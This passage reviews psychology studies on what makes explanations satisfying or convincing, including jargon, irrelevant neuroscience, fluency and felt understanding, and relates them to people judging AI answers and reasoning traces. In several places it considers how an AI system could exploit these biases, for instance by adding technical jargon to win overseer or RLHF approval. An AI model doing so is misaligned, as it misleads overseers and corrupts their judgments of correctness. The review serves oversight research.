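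The preference for complexity has limits. Blom and colleagues tested computer-generated explanations on 123 members of the public and five industry experts. The computer produced the explanations from its own logical inferences about maritime patrol and weather. Participants generally preferred the more complex versions, but wanted the system to leave out low-level logical steps, even though every step had contributed to its conclusion. They also gave lower ratings to explanations that spelled out common knowledge or unnecessary background.

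### Jargon in circular explanations

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) found that technical vocabulary can make a bad explanation more satisfying, even though, unlike additional causes, which can add information, it may add none that a layperson can use. They ran nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 participants. The first three dealt with unfamiliar phenomena, such as the light that some sweets give off when crushed.

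Each of these experiments used a different kind of explanation. A circular explanation restated the fact, for example by saying that crushing the sweet can result in visible light. A minimal explanation gave part of the mechanism. A complete one described every main step: crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy, which the material absorbs and re-emits as visible light. The researchers either added jargon, such as a reference to colliding "charged leptons", or replaced some of the plain wording with it, keeping the length about the same. Participants rated satisfaction and comprehensibility from 1 to 7. The table shows how much jargon changed the average ratings.

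| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not reliable) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 (not reliable) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not reliable) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Replacing plain wording with jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, even though it also made them harder to understand. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that judges simply prefer whatever is easy to process. For minimal and complete explanations, the plain version was always easier to follow and at least as satisfying as the technical one.

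Cruz and Lombrozo propose that laypeople notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. One of their questions was why scented candles cause bladder cancer. A reader who learns only that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate can tell that something is missing. If the explanation also mentions "base excision repair", the reader may suppose that this term refers to the missing step. Jargon can't have this effect on a complete explanation, because it has no such gap.

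In the next experiment, 1,014 participants were asked directly how many gaps each explanation had. Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.80 points and made them seem to have fewer gaps. Jargon made the source seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations, but it raised satisfaction only for the circular ones, so perceived expertise alone can't explain the difference.

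Cruz and Lombrozo replaced the technical terms with meaningless invented words, to rule out the possibility that some readers knew the terms and learned something from them. "Hydrolysis and acidogenesis", for example, became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". Circular explanations containing the invented words were still more satisfying than the plain ones, by about 0.4 points, and again seemed to have fewer gaps. Another experiment put invented words into mock social media posts and showed each participant only one of the posts to be rated, and the advantage was about 0.3 points. Readers could not have gained any understanding from these words, so the extra satisfaction did not come from understanding more.

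Even so, jargon did not make a circular explanation as satisfying as a complete one. A later experiment randomly assigned people to circular or complete explanations, and its estimates imply initial average ratings of about 2.9 for plain circular explanations, 3.8 for circular ones with jargon and 4.3 for plain complete ones. Jargon therefore closed roughly two thirds of the gap. A judge who saw only circular explanations would reward the jargon, but would tend to prefer a plain complete explanation if one were available.

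The circular explanations were uninformative rather than wrong, whereas an AI system's false justification may contain a detailed mechanism with no obvious gap. The experiments covered only five topics, and the participants had little reason to suspect that the jargon was made up. Cruz and Lombrozo expect that better-informed or more sceptical readers would respond differently.

### Questions and rewriting as remedies

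If jargon works by hiding gaps, exposing the gaps should weaken its effect. Cruz and Lombrozo tested two ways to expose them. In one experiment, participants rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about the mechanism, and rated the explanation again. In the candle example, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. Only the complete explanations contained the answer. In another experiment, participants read circular explanations and then had to explain the same phenomena in their own words.

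Both remedies roughly halved the advantage of jargon. The figures below are for satisfaction with circular explanations, calculated from the published estimates.

| Remedy | Advantage of jargon before | Advantage after | Change in rating with jargon | Change in rating without jargon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a follow-up question | 0.96 | 0.55 | −0.22 | +0.19 |
| Writing one's own explanation | 1.09 | 0.54 | −0.42 | +0.13 |

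Writing an explanation lowered the ratings of the jargon-filled texts more than answering a question did. Almost half of the improvement from the follow-up question came from higher ratings for plain circular explanations, even though those explanations were no better than before. The estimates also imply that the question lowered ratings of complete explanations with jargon by about 0.21 points, nearly as much as it lowered ratings of circular ones with jargon. The question mainly made people less impressed by jargon. These changes are small and uncertain, but they give no sign that it helped people tell circular explanations from complete ones.

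Only 22% of the explanations that people wrote after reading a text with jargon kept any of it. Before writing, people whose explanations lost the jargon could not reliably predict how 421 other participants would rate those explanations (a correlation of 0.06). After writing, their predictions were slightly better (0.16). An overseer who tries to reproduce a justification may therefore also learn how little of it they could use.

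In the asthma case, an overseer who reads that asthma "protects" patients through some technical-sounding process could try to write down how the process works, and might notice that the explanation only names it. This would not help the overseer catch a false mechanism that they could repeat fluently, and an AI system could answer a follow-up question with more jargon.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

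The best-known research on technical explanations concerns neuroscience. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original experiments, which Weisberg, Keil and colleagues published in 2008. Participants read about psychological findings such as the curse of knowledge, which is people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, such as people's trouble taking someone else's point of view, while bad ones restated it. Half of the explanations also contained an irrelevant statement that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe.

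All groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not among 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying with neuroscience than without it.

Adding neuroscience had also made the explanations longer, so Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins varied length separately in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015). On a scale from −3 to 3, neuroscience raised the average rating by 0.23 points and extra length raised it by 0.22, even though the extra words added nothing to the explanation. Good explanations were rated 0.71 points higher than bad ones. If the effects are additive, a long, bad explanation with neuroscience would still score about a quarter of a point below a short, good one without it.

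In their second experiment, participants saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and picked the more satisfying one or said that the two were equal. They picked the good one in 72.0% of trials when both contained neuroscience, 63.5% when neither did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did. This last condition comes close to testing the opposite mistake, preferring a bad technical explanation to a good plain one. The neuroscience made people worse at recognising the good explanation, but they still picked it more often than the one third expected by chance. The effect came mainly from undergraduates. Among online workers, results did not differ reliably between trials where only the bad explanation contained neuroscience and trials where neither did.

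In 84% of the reasons that mentioned the brain, participants treated it as making the explanation better. A few participants recognized that it did not, including one who objected to "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

In a third experiment, Weisberg and colleagues found that plain references to "brain scans" worked as well as technical ones to "fMRI scans" and named brain areas, so the vocabulary itself seems to have mattered little. This is consistent with the results for invented words. Cruz and Lombrozo compared jargon with nothing in its place, whereas Weisberg and colleagues compared it with a plain statement about the brain, which could make a gap seem filled just as well. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, found little support for the claim that brain images are unusually persuasive.

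Later evidence supports a modest effect of neuroscience on ratings, at least for some readers. Väth and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which combined 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a small but statistically clear effect among laypeople. In their own study, run between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Good explanations scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while bad ones scored close to zero either way. Results varied so much between years that the overall pattern became stable only after about 400 students.

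The classroom experiment used a single finding, so Väth and colleagues also ran an online experiment with all 18 of the original findings and 430 participants. Neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. The experiment showed no clear sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. The original researchers had found that difference, and the gap-filling account predicts it. Good explanations averaged 0.89 on a scale from −3 to 3. Bad ones, which explained nothing, averaged 0.20, slightly above neutral, and some experts gave them two or three points.

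### Detail from more basic sciences

Neuroscience might appeal to people because it describes the mind in terms of something more basic. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) describes an earlier test of this idea, in which Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor took good and bad explanations from six fields and added irrelevant language from the next more basic field, such as chemistry in an explanation from biology. People rated explanations with the added language higher across the sciences, and the effect was somewhat stronger when neuroscience was added to psychology. Their preference for good explanations over bad ones was more consistent than their preference for the added language. In Penn Almanac's *People prefer reductive explanations*, Weisberg says the irrelevant detail gives an explanation a "bump".

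This broader effect has not replicated well. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed to reproduce it in three preregistered online experiments, some of which used the original materials. They suggest that the effect is weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records another failure. That attempt is weaker evidence because it also failed to find a reliable difference between good and bad explanations, which was a particularly strong result in the original study. The sample may have been too small, or the participants may not have read carefully. An overseer's attraction to irrelevant science is therefore best documented for neuroscience, where the effect is small.

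### Complexity as a sign of expertise

Readers might also value complexity because it suggests that the writer knows the subject. In Zemla and colleagues' study, explanations that seemed more complex also seemed more likely to come from an expert (a correlation of 0.55). But the researchers could not show that this was why complex explanations got better ratings. Length and the number of root causes still predicted quality after they accounted for perceived expertise.

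Harsch and Kendeou (2025), in *The contributions of explanation simplicity and source expertise to evaluations*, designed three experiments to separate these two influences. They showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and varied how simple each one was, how expert its source was and how noticeable these features were. Readers judged which explanation was more likely, much as an overseer does with two conflicting answers. If readers stopped preferring complex explanations once they knew which source was the expert, they had probably been using complexity to guess at expertise. An overseer comparing two answers from the same AI system can't use the source to choose between them, and so might rely more on how expert each answer sounds.

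### When complexity wins and when simplicity does

People tend to prefer simple explanations when they doubt which causes were present, and complex ones when they accept the causes but wonder whether they were enough to produce the outcome. An alien doctor knows that either diagnosis would produce the symptoms, so a second disease only adds another claim that has to be true. A reader of a forum answer usually takes the stated causes as facts, and each one makes the outcome easier to understand. An overseer could be in either position. One who suspects an AI system of inventing facts has a reason to prefer fewer claims, while one who trusts its facts may give it credit for every cause it adds.

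An explanation can be structurally complex but easy to process, and Cruz and Lombrozo's participants liked this kind best. They preferred complete explanations, which had more steps, to circular ones. In complete explanations, they liked plain wording at least as much as jargon, which helped only when steps were missing.

However, being satisfied with an explanation is different from believing it. Weisberg and colleagues note that satisfaction often has little to do with accuracy, and someone can find an explanation satisfying and still want to check it. The first three experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo showed signs that jargon made people more inclined to ask an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true, which would make an overseer more careful. We therefore can't calculate a judge's false acceptance rate from satisfaction ratings, or how much a 0.7-point rise in satisfaction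 would increase it.

Satisfaction could still affect the training of AI systems. Overseers in RLHF may choose the more satisfying of two answers without being convinced that it is true, and the reward model would learn from that choice. Cruz and Lombrozo warn that language models could learn to include jargon by default because readers respond to it.

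## Studies of how well people judge their own understanding

An overseer who finds a justification satisfying will often feel that they understand it, and may take that feeling as a sign that the answer is right. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate their understanding of how things work, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. They have also tested whether people mistake fluency, the feeling that something is easy to process, for truth.

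### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002, with a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants learned to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings than at the start.

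The drop in self-rated understanding is typically moderate. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the scale to measure how well people thought they understood an AI system. The average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after the 40 participants wrote down how the system worked.

Rozenblit and Keil found that ratings fell most for causal mechanisms, such as how devices and natural phenomena like tides work. Ratings fell little or not at all for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, and for procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the illusion. Other researchers have since found it for political policies, economic issues and mental disorders, and in experts as well as novices. An AI system's justification often describes how causes produce an outcome, and people overestimate their understanding of this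 kind of knowledge most.

Chromik and colleagues summarise the reasons Rozenblit and Keil gave for this. People who can name the main parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. People also seldom practise explaining complex things, and they have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain. They know at once whether they can name the capital of France, but they can picture a zipper's teeth and slider without noticing that they can't explain how the zipper works.

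*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests one way that misunderstanding the question may cause some of the drop. A person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio waves carry sound. People who rate their understanding of a device may likewise be thinking of how to use it, and realise only when they start writing that the experimenter meant something harder. On this account, they were right about what they knew but answered an easier question. An overseer could similarly think they understand a justification because they understand what it recommends, even if they don't understand why.

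### Explaining one thing lowers ratings of others

The usual explanation for the drop in people's ratings of their own understanding is that writing exposes gaps in their knowledge, so someone who tries to explain a zipper discovers what they don't know about zippers. If this were the only cause, trying to explain a zipper should not change how well they think they understand other things.

In 2023, Meyers and colleagues ran experiments whose method the psychologist Julianne Wilson describes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. Participants rated how well they understood six items, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Ratings also fell for the five unexplained items, even when these came from a different domain. In two of the experiments, some participants copied out an explanation instead of writing their own, and their ratings also fell, though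 by less.

These participants had not looked for gaps in their knowledge of the unexplained items, so the fall in their ratings of those items must have another cause. They may have concluded that they generally overrate themselves, or formed a stricter idea of what understanding requires. The study's layout may also have contributed. Wilson points out that participants gave all their second ratings on one page, which encouraged them to compare the items, whereas Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated each item separately.

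In Wilson's first experiment, participants rated their understanding of twelve devices and explained six of them. She expected ratings to drop less for the unexplained devices, but they dropped more. The quality of the explanations did not affect how far the drop spread. In a second experiment, the drop partly lasted for a week, including for devices that participants had not seen before. Writing explanations again then lowered ratings more than it had the first time.

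Wilson also raises regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average when people rate again. This could explain some individual changes, but it pulls low ratings up as well as high ratings down, so by itself it does not easily explain why the average falls.

Because the loss of confidence spreads to other items, an overseer would not have to explain every justification to become more modest about all of them. Wilson also cites evidence that careful reflection on an explanation lowers ratings, though less than writing one. The drawback of the spread is that a general loss of confidence doesn't help an overseer decide which justification to doubt.

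Suppose a hypothetical overseer accepts 80 of 100 right answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones. If writing explanations made this overseer stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, they might accept 67 of the right answers and 34 of the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the criterion would rise by 0.4 while discriminability stayed the same. The share of accepted answers that are right would rise from 62% to 66%, but the overseer would reject 13 more right answers. None of these experiments measured whether explaining also makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

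### When easy reading makes a claim seem true

Fluency research comes closer to an overseer's decision, because participants judge whether statements are true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements about which country a city is in, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half named well-known cities and half obscure ones. Some statements were in blue or red, which were easy to read against the white background, and others were in colours that were harder to read, such as yellow and light blue. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements to be true more often than chance would predict, and the harder-to-read ones about as often as chance would predict.

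The colour of a sentence has nothing to do with where Osorno is, so people were relying on a feeling unrelated to whether the statement was true. But the effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a judge who accepted 50% of the hard-to-read statements would accept about 55% of the easy ones.

Repetition has a larger effect. People rate statements they have encountered before as truer than new ones, and a common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process. A meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues found an effect of 0.49 standard deviations, which would raise the judge's 50% to about 69%. An overseer who reads many answers from the same AI system will see some of its claims repeatedly, and may find them more convincing for that reason alone.

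Changing a statement's colour or repeating it does not make its structure simpler. "Osorno is in Chile" has the same content in yellow as in blue. The studies of colour and repetition therefore isolate the effect of ease of processing, which the alien-disease experiments could not fully separate from the number of causes. However, a sentence about a city contains no reasoning to check, so a judge who knows no geography has almost nothing but a feeling to go on. A reader of a long justification can look for errors in it.

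### Long words and difficult fonts

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, studied how needlessly complex wording affects readers' opinion of a writer. Most undergraduates admit to making their vocabulary more complex to seem intelligent. But in three experiments that varied the complexity of texts, Oppenheimer found that readers thought writers were less intelligent when their texts were more complex.

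Oppenheimer's result seems to conflict with Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that jargon made the source of an explanation seem more expert, but the two concern different kinds of difficult wording. A long word that replaces a familiar one, such as "utilise" for "use", only adds effort, and readers can see that it was unnecessary. A technical term in an explanation might refer to something real that the reader has not learned about. An AI system that tried to impress overseers would therefore do better with technical terms than with pompous prose. However, Oppenheimer's participants judged the author's intelligence, and a reader may think a writer clumsy but still believe what they wrote.

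If easy reading makes people too trusting, difficult reading might make them more careful. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported such an effect in 2007. They gave 40 students three problems whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Students did better when the problems were in a hard-to-read font, apparently because the difficulty prompted them to think again.

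The finding did not replicate. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Meyer, Frederick and colleagues combined the original data with 16 replication attempts. Across all 17 studies, the font had no effect on how many problems people solved. Making justifications harder to read is therefore not a promising way to get overseers to check them.

The finding that repetition makes people more likely to judge a statement true has the strongest support of the fluency effects discussed here. The effect of colour is much smaller, and the benefit of difficult fonts has failed to replicate.

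### Learning to distrust fluency

People may rely on fluency because it is usually a reasonable guide to truth. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that people learn from experience that statements which are easy to process tend to be true, so different experience should change the habit. The first experiment repeated the usual result, that people judge fluent statements to be more true. The author then added a learning phase in which fluent statements tended to be false, and participants went on to judge fluent statements to be less true. In a third experiment, people who had learned to distrust statements shown in easily visible colours also became less inclined to believe statements they had seen before.

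Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, found that people had more trouble learning to treat fluency as a sign of falsehood when it came from repetition than when it came from colour. Repetition also produces the stronger bias.

These experiments suggest a remedy in which overseers practise on answers already known to be right or wrong, including many that are readable and wrong. The practice set would need care, because overseers who learned that readable answers are usually wrong would start to reject good writing, which is no better than accepting bad reasoning. If an AI system writes all its answers equally well, overseers need to learn that readability is unrelated to correctness. The experiments reversed people's reliance on fluency, and teaching people to ignore it may be harder.

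### Feeling that one understands an AI system

Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI system's predictions give people a false sense of understanding. Their participants played private lenders on a loan website. An AI system predicted each applicant's risk of missing a payment from seven facts, such as education and credit history. The system was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. This one had 100 trees, too many for a reader to follow them all.

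The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used method that splits a prediction into one contribution for each fact:

predicted risk = average risk + sum of the contributions

The average risk was 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points. A table showed 16 applicants at a time, with facts that raised the risk in red and facts that lowered it in blue. The table is much easier to understand than 100 trees, but it doesn't show how the facts interact. A fact may matter a great deal for one applicant and hardly at all for another, depending on the rest of the application.

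In one study, a moderator supervised 40 participants over video. In the other, 107 people with university degrees worked alone online. Both groups explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the system made its predictions, took a test, and saw their scores. The online group had also rated their understanding earlier, after seeing predictions without explanations. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

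| Participants had just | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| Seen predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Written their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taken the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seen their test scores | 3.73 | 3.64 |

A rating of 4 meant that participants thought they knew which facts mattered more than others. In six of the test's eight questions, participants predicted the system's output for an applicant, choosing from five ranges such as 0–20%. In the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both had learned a little.

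Writing an explanation clearly reduced confidence only in the supervised group. They averaged 10.9 minutes on the writing, compared with 6.7 minutes for the online group, and had already spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations. In the online group, the drop after writing was small enough to be due to chance, and confidence fell only when participants saw their test scores, not when they took the test. People who rate AI answers for pay, alone and under time pressure, are probably more like the online group. For them, a test with feedback looks like a better remedy than asking them to explain.

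We can't tell from the study whether the explanations improved people's real understanding, because everyone who took the test had seen them. The initial rise from 4.33 to 4.75 isn't necessarily due to the explanations either, since participants had also spent more time looking at predictions by then. The final ratings may even have been too low, because they fell below what the online group had claimed before seeing any explanation. The firmest result is that people stayed confident through a test on which they did poorly, until they saw the answers.

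### The same text from a chatbot

People also tend to overestimate their understanding more after searching for explanations online. The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* tested whether a chatbot has a similar effect, using four questions and 102 university students. One group asked for explanations from a custom version of ChatGPT whose answers the experimenters had controlled in advance. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received no explanations. The students predicted how well they could explain the answers, wrote their explanations, and then rated what they had written.

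The chatbot group had the largest gap between prediction and later self-rating. According to human coders and measures of the text, this group's explanations were also less accurate than those of students who got the same texts directly, so the difference must have come from how the students received the texts. The chatbot group may have read less carefully because they had asked for the answer and got it, or because they felt they could always ask again.

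The gap may have grown because the chatbot made students more confident, or because they wrote worse explanations and noticed. In either case, their predictions of what they could explain were inaccurate.

Wilson describes a related effect, in which people claimed to understand invented phenomena better after hearing that scientists understood them and that the knowledge was easy to obtain. The 2026 essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that such illusions will grow as AI and other outside sources become easier to use, partly because people may mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. An overseer is in a similar position when an AI system that seems knowledgeable about the subject gives a justification on request.

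### From "I follow this" to "this is right"

Several steps connect these findings to a mistaken verdict. A readable but wrong justification makes an overseer feel that they follow it. The overseer overestimates how much they have understood, so they do not notice that a step is missing or false. They then take the feeling of understanding as evidence that the answer is right, and accept it.

Research on the illusion of explanatory depth supports the claim that people overestimate their understanding. Chromik and colleagues' study extends this to explanations of an AI system, and the fluency experiments show that how easily people process a single sentence can affect whether they judge it true. But the studies of felt understanding did not ask anyone to accept or reject an answer. Participants in the loan study predicted the system's outputs and did not judge whether they were right. Someone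 could predict the outputs perfectly and still reject many of them, or understand very little and refuse to rely on the system.

Research on political opinions gives a reason to doubt that people's acceptance of a claim changes with how well they feel they understand it. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people took less extreme positions on policies after trying to explain how the policies worked. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* lists two later papers that tried and failed to replicate this. In one of them, Walker and colleagues concluded that exposing people's illusion of knowledge did not make their views less extreme. People can apparently learn that they understand less than they thought and keep the same opinion. Overseers may be more willing to change their minds, since they are less attached to an AI system's answer than to their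 politics, but that too needs testing.

These studies also didn't compare simple justifications with complex ones. The loan explanations simplified a complex system, but no group saw a fuller account. If people overestimated their understanding of simple and complex justifications equally, the illusion would make overseers too trusting without favouring either kind. It would favour simple, wrong answers only if simplicity increased overseers' feeling of understanding more than their ability to spot mistakes, and only the direct test can show whether it does.

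## Experiments in which people judge AI answers with explanations

Other experiments ask people whether an AI system's answer is correct, which is the decision an overseer makes. Some participants see only the answer, while others also see an explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes two earlier results. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same for explanations written by language models, but people in their study relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation was inconsistent.

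### Exam problems the judges could not solve

Palod and colleagues wanted judges who could follow an explanation but could not work out the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model; four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and could earn 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a $3 base payment.

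There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's reasoning trace, the long text that the model writes before it answers, and the third saw a summary of that trace in under 250 words. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, generated by another model, which gave reasons the answer was correct even when it was wrong. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

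The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The second column of figures is the false acceptance rate, and the last column is discriminability, calculated from the first two.

| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
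| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

All five groups did badly. Even the best were right only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### Whether the reasoning traces misled people

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw reasoning traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. People who saw one-sided explanations accepted 14 points more of the right answers and four points more of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that both are "persuasive but not informative", because they lead people to accept answers regardless of correctness. But an explanation that only persuaded would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, so the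 figures don't support this conclusion for traces. They fit it slightly better for one-sided explanations.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, not the share of wrong answers that people accepted. They write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But it was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 41.9% for traces. They attribute the answer-only group's high figure to its members' limited knowledge of the subjects, which may be true, but the other groups had the same limitation.

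The study is too small to show that traces are harmless. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. False acceptance was almost the same in the trace group and the answer-only group, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −14 to +14 points, so the traces could have lowered false acceptance to 40% or raised it to 68%. The interval would be wider if it accounted for each person making four of these judgments. The increase in acceptance of right answers could be very small, since its interval is roughly 2 to 28 points.

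An appendix to the paper reports further tests, using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. These tests compare every other group with the two-sided group. None compares traces with the answer alone, so they can't settle whether traces mislead people.

### Arguments for and against

Two-sided explanations had the lowest false acceptance rate. In the appendix, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017). People who saw two-sided explanations also made more correct judgments than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032).

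Both results are weaker than they look. They are the only two statistically significant results among the appendix's twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, and the model's confidence intervals are narrower than usual for samples of this size. Comparing the 58% and 47% false acceptance rates directly gives an interval of about −3 to 25 points. Palod and colleagues report an interval of −2.6 to 17.0 points for the difference in correct judgments. Both intervals include zero. A study would need about 800 judgments of wrong answers in each group (200 people judging four each) to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 54% to 47%.

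If the difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations is real, most of it seems to come from how readily people accepted answers. People who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and they were only slightly better at telling the two apart (discriminability of 0.54 compared with 0.44). People who saw the reasoning trace did just as well as those who saw both sides, although Palod and colleagues call the two-sided explanation the only one that genuinely helped people tell right from wrong.

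The paper's sample problem suggests why the benefit might be modest. It asks for the value of an integral, and R1's answer is right. The arguments against the answer are that someone might have misapplied a symmetry rule, forgotten to halve the result, or got a sign wrong, but R1 made none of these mistakes. A judge who knows some calculus could use the list to decide what to check, but a judge who doesn't will learn only that mistakes are possible, which is equally true of right and wrong answers.

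*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier study of fact-checking, also tested contrastive explanations, which give both sides. It found that people were less confident with either one-sided or contrastive explanations than with retrieved evidence, whether their judgments were right or wrong. They were still overconfident in their wrong judgments. Debate also gives a judge both sides, but they come from two systems competing to win.

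### Explanations that people found helpful

After each judgment, Palod and colleagues asked whether the explanation had helped participants understand how the AI system reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, with no connection to how R1 reached its answers. Similarly, in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found R1's traces harder to understand and more mentally demanding than any other kind of reasoning tested, including summaries and explanations written afterwards.

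Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the explanation helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). We would expect this if people took a feeling of understanding as evidence that an answer was right. But participants rated the explanation after judging the answer, so some may have called an explanation unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

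### Solving problems with an AI system's help

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, ran a much larger experiment, with 559 people. Participants solved ten logic problems of the kind used in US law school admissions, with help from an AI system that got five of the ten right. Some saw only the system's answers, some saw each answer with a summary of the system's reasoning, and some saw a full reasoning trace and then pressed a button to reveal the answer. Afterwards, participants estimated their own scores and rated their trust in the system.

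| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries made people trust the system more but did not help them solve more problems. The comparison is fair because the same model, GPT-5, produced the output for both groups. But the number of problems solved does not show how often people accepted wrong answers. The system was right on half of the problems, so if summaries made people follow it more often whether it was right or wrong, the gains and losses would roughly cancel.

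People who saw full traces solved fewer problems than either of the other groups. Copying the system's answers would have earned a score of five. Participants who saw only the answer averaged 1.18 problems more than that, and those who saw full traces averaged 0.46 more. This may be because they relied more on the system. Judging by written comments, about 35% of the full-trace group used it as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. Some also found the traces a burden, and one asked the system to "dumb it down".

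We can't be sure that the traces caused the lower scores. GPT-5's full reasoning is hidden, so Fernandes and colleagues took the traces from a different model, gpt-oss-20b. They chose problems on which both models scored the same, but the models may still have differed in how clearly they wrote or how well they answered follow-up questions. Only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer, which could also have affected their scores.

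Participants in all three groups overestimated their scores, and the full-trace group overestimated the most, by 2.44 problems. Its members' estimates were no higher than those of people who saw only the answer, but they solved fewer problems and did not notice, so the gap was larger.

Participants performed worst with traces in this experiment, but traces tied for the best performance in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. The experiments differed in design and in how much participants could do without help. People can often solve logic problems by thinking about them, and reading a long trace may have replaced that thinking. The people judging the exam problems could do little of the reasoning themselves, so a trace had little to replace.

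### Longer explanations

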